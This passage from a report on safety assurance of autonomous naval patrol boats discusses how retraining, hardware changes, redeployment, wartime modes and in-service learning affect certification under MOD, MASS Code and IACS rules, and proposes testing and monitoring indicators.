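The network was trained on the old camera's images, and the sharper camera's larger images take longer to process. If confirming a contact now takes eight seconds instead of five, the boat travels 82 metres before it starts to brake and needs another 120 to stop. To stop 50 metres short of a kayak, it has to detect the kayak at 252 metres, but the builder has demonstrated detection only out to 225 metres. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) requires teams to analyse such differences when they have demonstrated an AI component with different hardware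 or sensor inputs. In a modular safety case, the team can use the contracts to identify which other claims relied on the five-second confirmation time.

A retrained network can lose abilities it used to have, which engineers call *catastrophic forgetting*. The ministry therefore requires tests of existing behaviour as well as new behaviour after an update. A single score can hide such a loss. For example, the old and new networks might each miss 20 of 1,000 recorded kayaks. If the old network's misses were spread over the day and the new one's all happen at dusk, evening patrols have become more dangerous even though the score is the same. The team should therefore compare the two versions' results for each kayak. It also needs fresh recordings from time to time, because developers who see results for the same 1,000 kayaks after every release will gradually tune the network to them.

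Moving the patrol boats to a foreign port may require new tests even though the software stays the same. At home, the operator expected each boat to meet ten unlit kayaks a year. Suppose each boat meets 300 unlit wooden fishing boats a year near the new port. Even if the patrol boats hit only one in 4,000 of them, the limit shown for kayaks, the fleet of ten would have a collision about every 16 months instead of every 40 years. The network may also not have been trained on fishing boats of this kind. The Defence Maritime Regulator warns that a vessel's risk category may change during its life, and wants the vessel's owners to agree with the Naval Authority and the regulator on what this means for assurance.

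Giving the supervisor a second boat can delay an order to stop the first, even though nothing aboard the first has changed. If the slowest supervisor takes 45 seconds to understand a problem and order a stop, but must first spend 30 seconds on an alarm from the other boat, the delay grows to 75 seconds. At 20 knots, the supervisor would then have to know about a stationary kayak when it is nearly 900 metres away, instead of 580. Besides a possible review of the centre's approval, the IMO Code calls for a separate manning document for each ship, and a plan for sharing watchkeeping that every administration involved has approved.

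### What the MASS Code requires after a change

The Code calls for an additional survey after major repairs or modifications to autonomous or remotely operated functions. Its examples include software updates that may affect "compatibility, security and stability", changes to the concept of operations, repairs after serious failures, and any change to the ship's list of control centres. The owner should re-evaluate the concept of operations after any change to hardware, software, operations or management. If the concept changes as a result, the owner should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment, and the administration may decide how much work that involves.

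Under these provisions, a retrained network could enter service without a survey or a new risk assessment. It may be compatible with the systems around it and run without crashing, and the concept of operations may still describe the boat correctly. The owner could then argue that the update was minor, even if the boat now fails to detect kayaks at dusk. The Code's examples are not exhaustive, so an administration could still insist on a survey. A navy that borrows the Code should state that retraining a safety-related network always requires one.

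The Code's table of documents has a similar gap. After a change to the approved concept, assumptions or conditions, it calls for updated drawings, a new risk assessment, and revisions to the task allocation and approval basis, but does not call again for the test plan or test reports. A certifier should request these too, because a claim in the revised risk assessment such as "the new network detects kayaks reliably" needs test results to support it.

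Under the Code, systems should also record enough data to reconstruct everything the ship did, including its automated decisions, and keep it for at least 30 days. That minimum is reasonable for investigating a collision but too short for finding faults that develop slowly. If the patrol boat's radar loses sensitivity over a winter, the autumn recordings that would reveal the decline may have been deleted by spring. The navy could keep full recordings of near misses, and a short daily summary of everything else, for the life of the boat.

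### How classification societies handle changes

The MASS Code identifies changes that need attention but gives less guidance on how to make them safely. For that, it refers to UR E22, a rule from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS). The current version, *Computer-based systems* (2023), applies to new ships contracted from July 2024.

Before a change, the responsible organisation must analyse how critical it is, which documents it affects, what tests it needs, and who must know about or approve it. The supplier tests the change as far as practicable before installing it. A further test aboard checks that the change works and has not damaged anything else. The previous version must remain available in case the new one fails. A change record lists the purpose, the versions and the test results.

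Adjusting a setting also counts as a change, which matters for AI because a setting can alter what a network reports without any new code. If a technician raises the network's confidence threshold for reporting a craft, the boat will have fewer false alarms but may miss more kayaks.

This is a good procedure for the patrol boat, but the IACS rule excludes systems covered by statutory regulations, such as navigation equipment required by SOLAS. The rule could therefore apply to the steering controls, but it is unclear whether it applies to the decision engine that commands them. ABS's *Requirements for Autonomous and Remote Control Functions* (2024) incorporates the rule, so a navy could reasonably extend it to the decision engine.

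Timing is a bigger problem because surveyors generally check change records at the annual survey, unless a change needs their approval beforehand. With monthly updates, a boat could go through eleven versions before anyone from outside looked at the records. Restoring an old version can also be unsafe if the hardware has changed. If the builder installs the sharper camera and its new software together, then restores the old software because of a fault, the old network has to interpret images unlike any it was trained on.

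### Every release or every three months?

Oliver suggests periodically taking a sample of a vessel's software and running it through the validated simulator again, where it should still pass. This might happen every three months at first, and less often as confidence grows.

Testing at fixed intervals is not enough for software that changes only when the builder releases an update. If an update arrives the day after a test, the patrol boat could have about 1,250 encounters before the next test. Repeating the same encounters when the software has not changed will mostly reproduce the old results. It would be better to test every release before it goes aboard and use the quarterly test for new encounters, such as those recorded at sea since the previous test. The quarterly test would also show whether a boat was running an unapproved version.

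The main objection to testing every release is the time it takes. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on defence systems that depend heavily on software, argues that recertifying from scratch after each patch cannot keep pace with weekly updates. It recommends a civilian tool, the Evidential Tool Bus, which produces a dated assurance record for each patch showing what changed and why. These records could save a certifier a lot of time, but even a complete record does not show that the changes are safe.

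Simulating the planner's decisions can be quick. A hundred fast computers that can run three million encounters in 50 hours could run 12,000 night encounters with kayaks in 12 minutes. The builder could run a short test after every patch and the full set after a major release. Tests of the camera network take longer, and sea trials longer still, so it makes sense to group changes to the network into a few releases a year.

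### Software that learns at sea

Oliver's quarterly test is most useful for software that keeps learning in service, because there is no new release to prompt a test. Oliver notes that such software may come to perform worse than when it was installed, although people expect it to improve. For example, a boat that meets no kayaks all winter might gradually lose its ability to recognise them before they reappear in spring.

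Such software is also harder to assure because any sample the team tests is out of date as soon as the boat goes back to sea. Ten boats that meet different traffic become ten different systems, so the team has to test each one, and a clean record for one boat is weaker evidence about the other nine. If a boat starts passing too close to yachts, the team has no list of changes to search for the cause.

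British policy does not forbid learning in service, but the Ministry of Defence asks for a plan to control and assure it. According to *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), American guidance only partly specifies how to detect drift (a gradual change that can make a model less accurate), when to retrain, and what performance an AI system must maintain. For now, the patrol boats should run only frozen software and collect data at sea for developers to use ashore.

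### What to count in service

The Ministry of Defence requires teams to monitor an AI system's surroundings and performance in service, and to withdraw an operational system that behaves outside acceptable bounds until somebody at the right level has reviewed it. To apply this to the patrol boats, the navy needs indicators linked to assumptions in the safety case. For the fleet of ten, they might be:

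| What to count | Assumption in the safety case | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses (passes within 50 metres) | About 8 a month | 20 in a month |
| Unplanned takeovers by the supervisor | 1 per 1,000 encounters, or about 4 a month | 12 in a month |
| Exits from the cameras' design domain | 2 per cent of patrol time | 10 per cent over three months |
| Distance at which the boat first detects a kayak | At least 225 metres in nearly all cases | Less than 171 metres for 15 kayaks out of 100 |
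| Time to get clear of an oncoming craft | Never more than 43 seconds | One turn of 46 seconds in the conditions the claim covers |

One slow turn refutes a claim about every turn. Claims about rates are harder to refute because rates vary by chance, but with an average of about four takeovers a month, 12 or more would occur in only about one month in 800. Detection distances can give the earliest warning. Even if all 15 kayaks were well clear of the boat's path and nobody was in danger, the claim about detection is still false.

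The navy could do some of the counting without new equipment by adding up alerts that the MASS Code already calls for. These occur when a ship enters a fallback state, when it cannot enter one after leaving its operational envelope, and when a critical system leaves or is about to leave its design domain. Published service records, such as the Leidos figures, often lack this information.

However, the boat cannot count the kayaks it never detects. To find missed kayaks, people could review a random sample of the video, and the harbour authority could give kayakers a number to call after a close pass. A drop in takeovers can also be a bad sign, because supervisors may have become complacent.

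Bad updates also take time to show up in the indicators. Installing a new version on two boats first puts fewer people at risk. But if the update doubles the rate of near misses, those boats will have about ten in three months instead of five, and even at the old rate, chance would produce ten or more in about one such period in 30. Trying the update on two boats is still sensible, provided the team also watches detection distances and takeovers. To make bad results harder to explain away, the navy should decide beforehand how it will respond to each result, such as by limiting speed to 12 knots until the team finds the cause.

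### When the COLREGs are no longer the aim

Oliver expects that in a task group, or possibly in wartime, complying with the COLREGs will no longer be the goal and operational advantage will matter more. Oliver calls this function "Wartonomy" and does not expect the commercial sector to provide it.

Suppose the patrol boat is escorting a supply ship through a strait at night, with its lights, radar and radio off to hide from the enemy. A ferry approaches from starboard. In peacetime the boat would give way, but its orders are now to stay between the supply ship and a hostile shore. The evidence about its hull and turning time still holds, but the simulator runs that scored it on giving way are no longer evidence of what it will do. The evidence about its radar is irrelevant while the radar is off, and without a radio link the team cannot count the supervisor as a safeguard. The ferry's crew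 may not see the boat, and if they do, they will expect it to follow the rules.

The Defence Maritime Regulator applies the COLREGs to every autonomous craft it registers as a vessel. Its guide has no separate provision for wartime, although the regulator can set its own rules where defence has an exemption from the law. JSP 936 is more helpful because it says risk analyses should cover hostile environments and operation outside the design domain, and it requires teams to demonstrate that the AI behaves safely when given inputs from outside that domain. But it does not explain how to do this for a ship deliberately ignoring the usual rules. Oliver says the navy will need a deep technical understanding of the system's performance and limits, and admits that wartime behaviour is much harder to validate at sea beyond normal task group operations or experiments.

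The team could certify wartime operation as a separate special feature, with its own concept of operations, hazard log and tests. It could reuse the simulator but would score different things, such as whether the boat keeps its position and avoids the ship it is escorting. The team should still measure how often the boat would hit a ferry, because a commander may accept a higher risk of this in war but needs to know how much higher.

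Updates will also be more urgent. If an enemy learns to fool the boat's cameras, the builder may have a fix by the next morning, and the commander may not be able to wait 50 hours for a full set of simulator runs. The navy should decide in peacetime which short tests an emergency update must pass and which limits apply until the rest are complete.

A wartime mode also affects the peacetime safety case. If a software fault or a mistaken command activated it in busy peacetime waters, the boat would stop giving way to ferries and yachts. The team therefore has to show that this cannot happen, perhaps by fitting a physical lock that only an authorised officer can open. After any update that changes the lock or the software behind it, the team would have to show this again.
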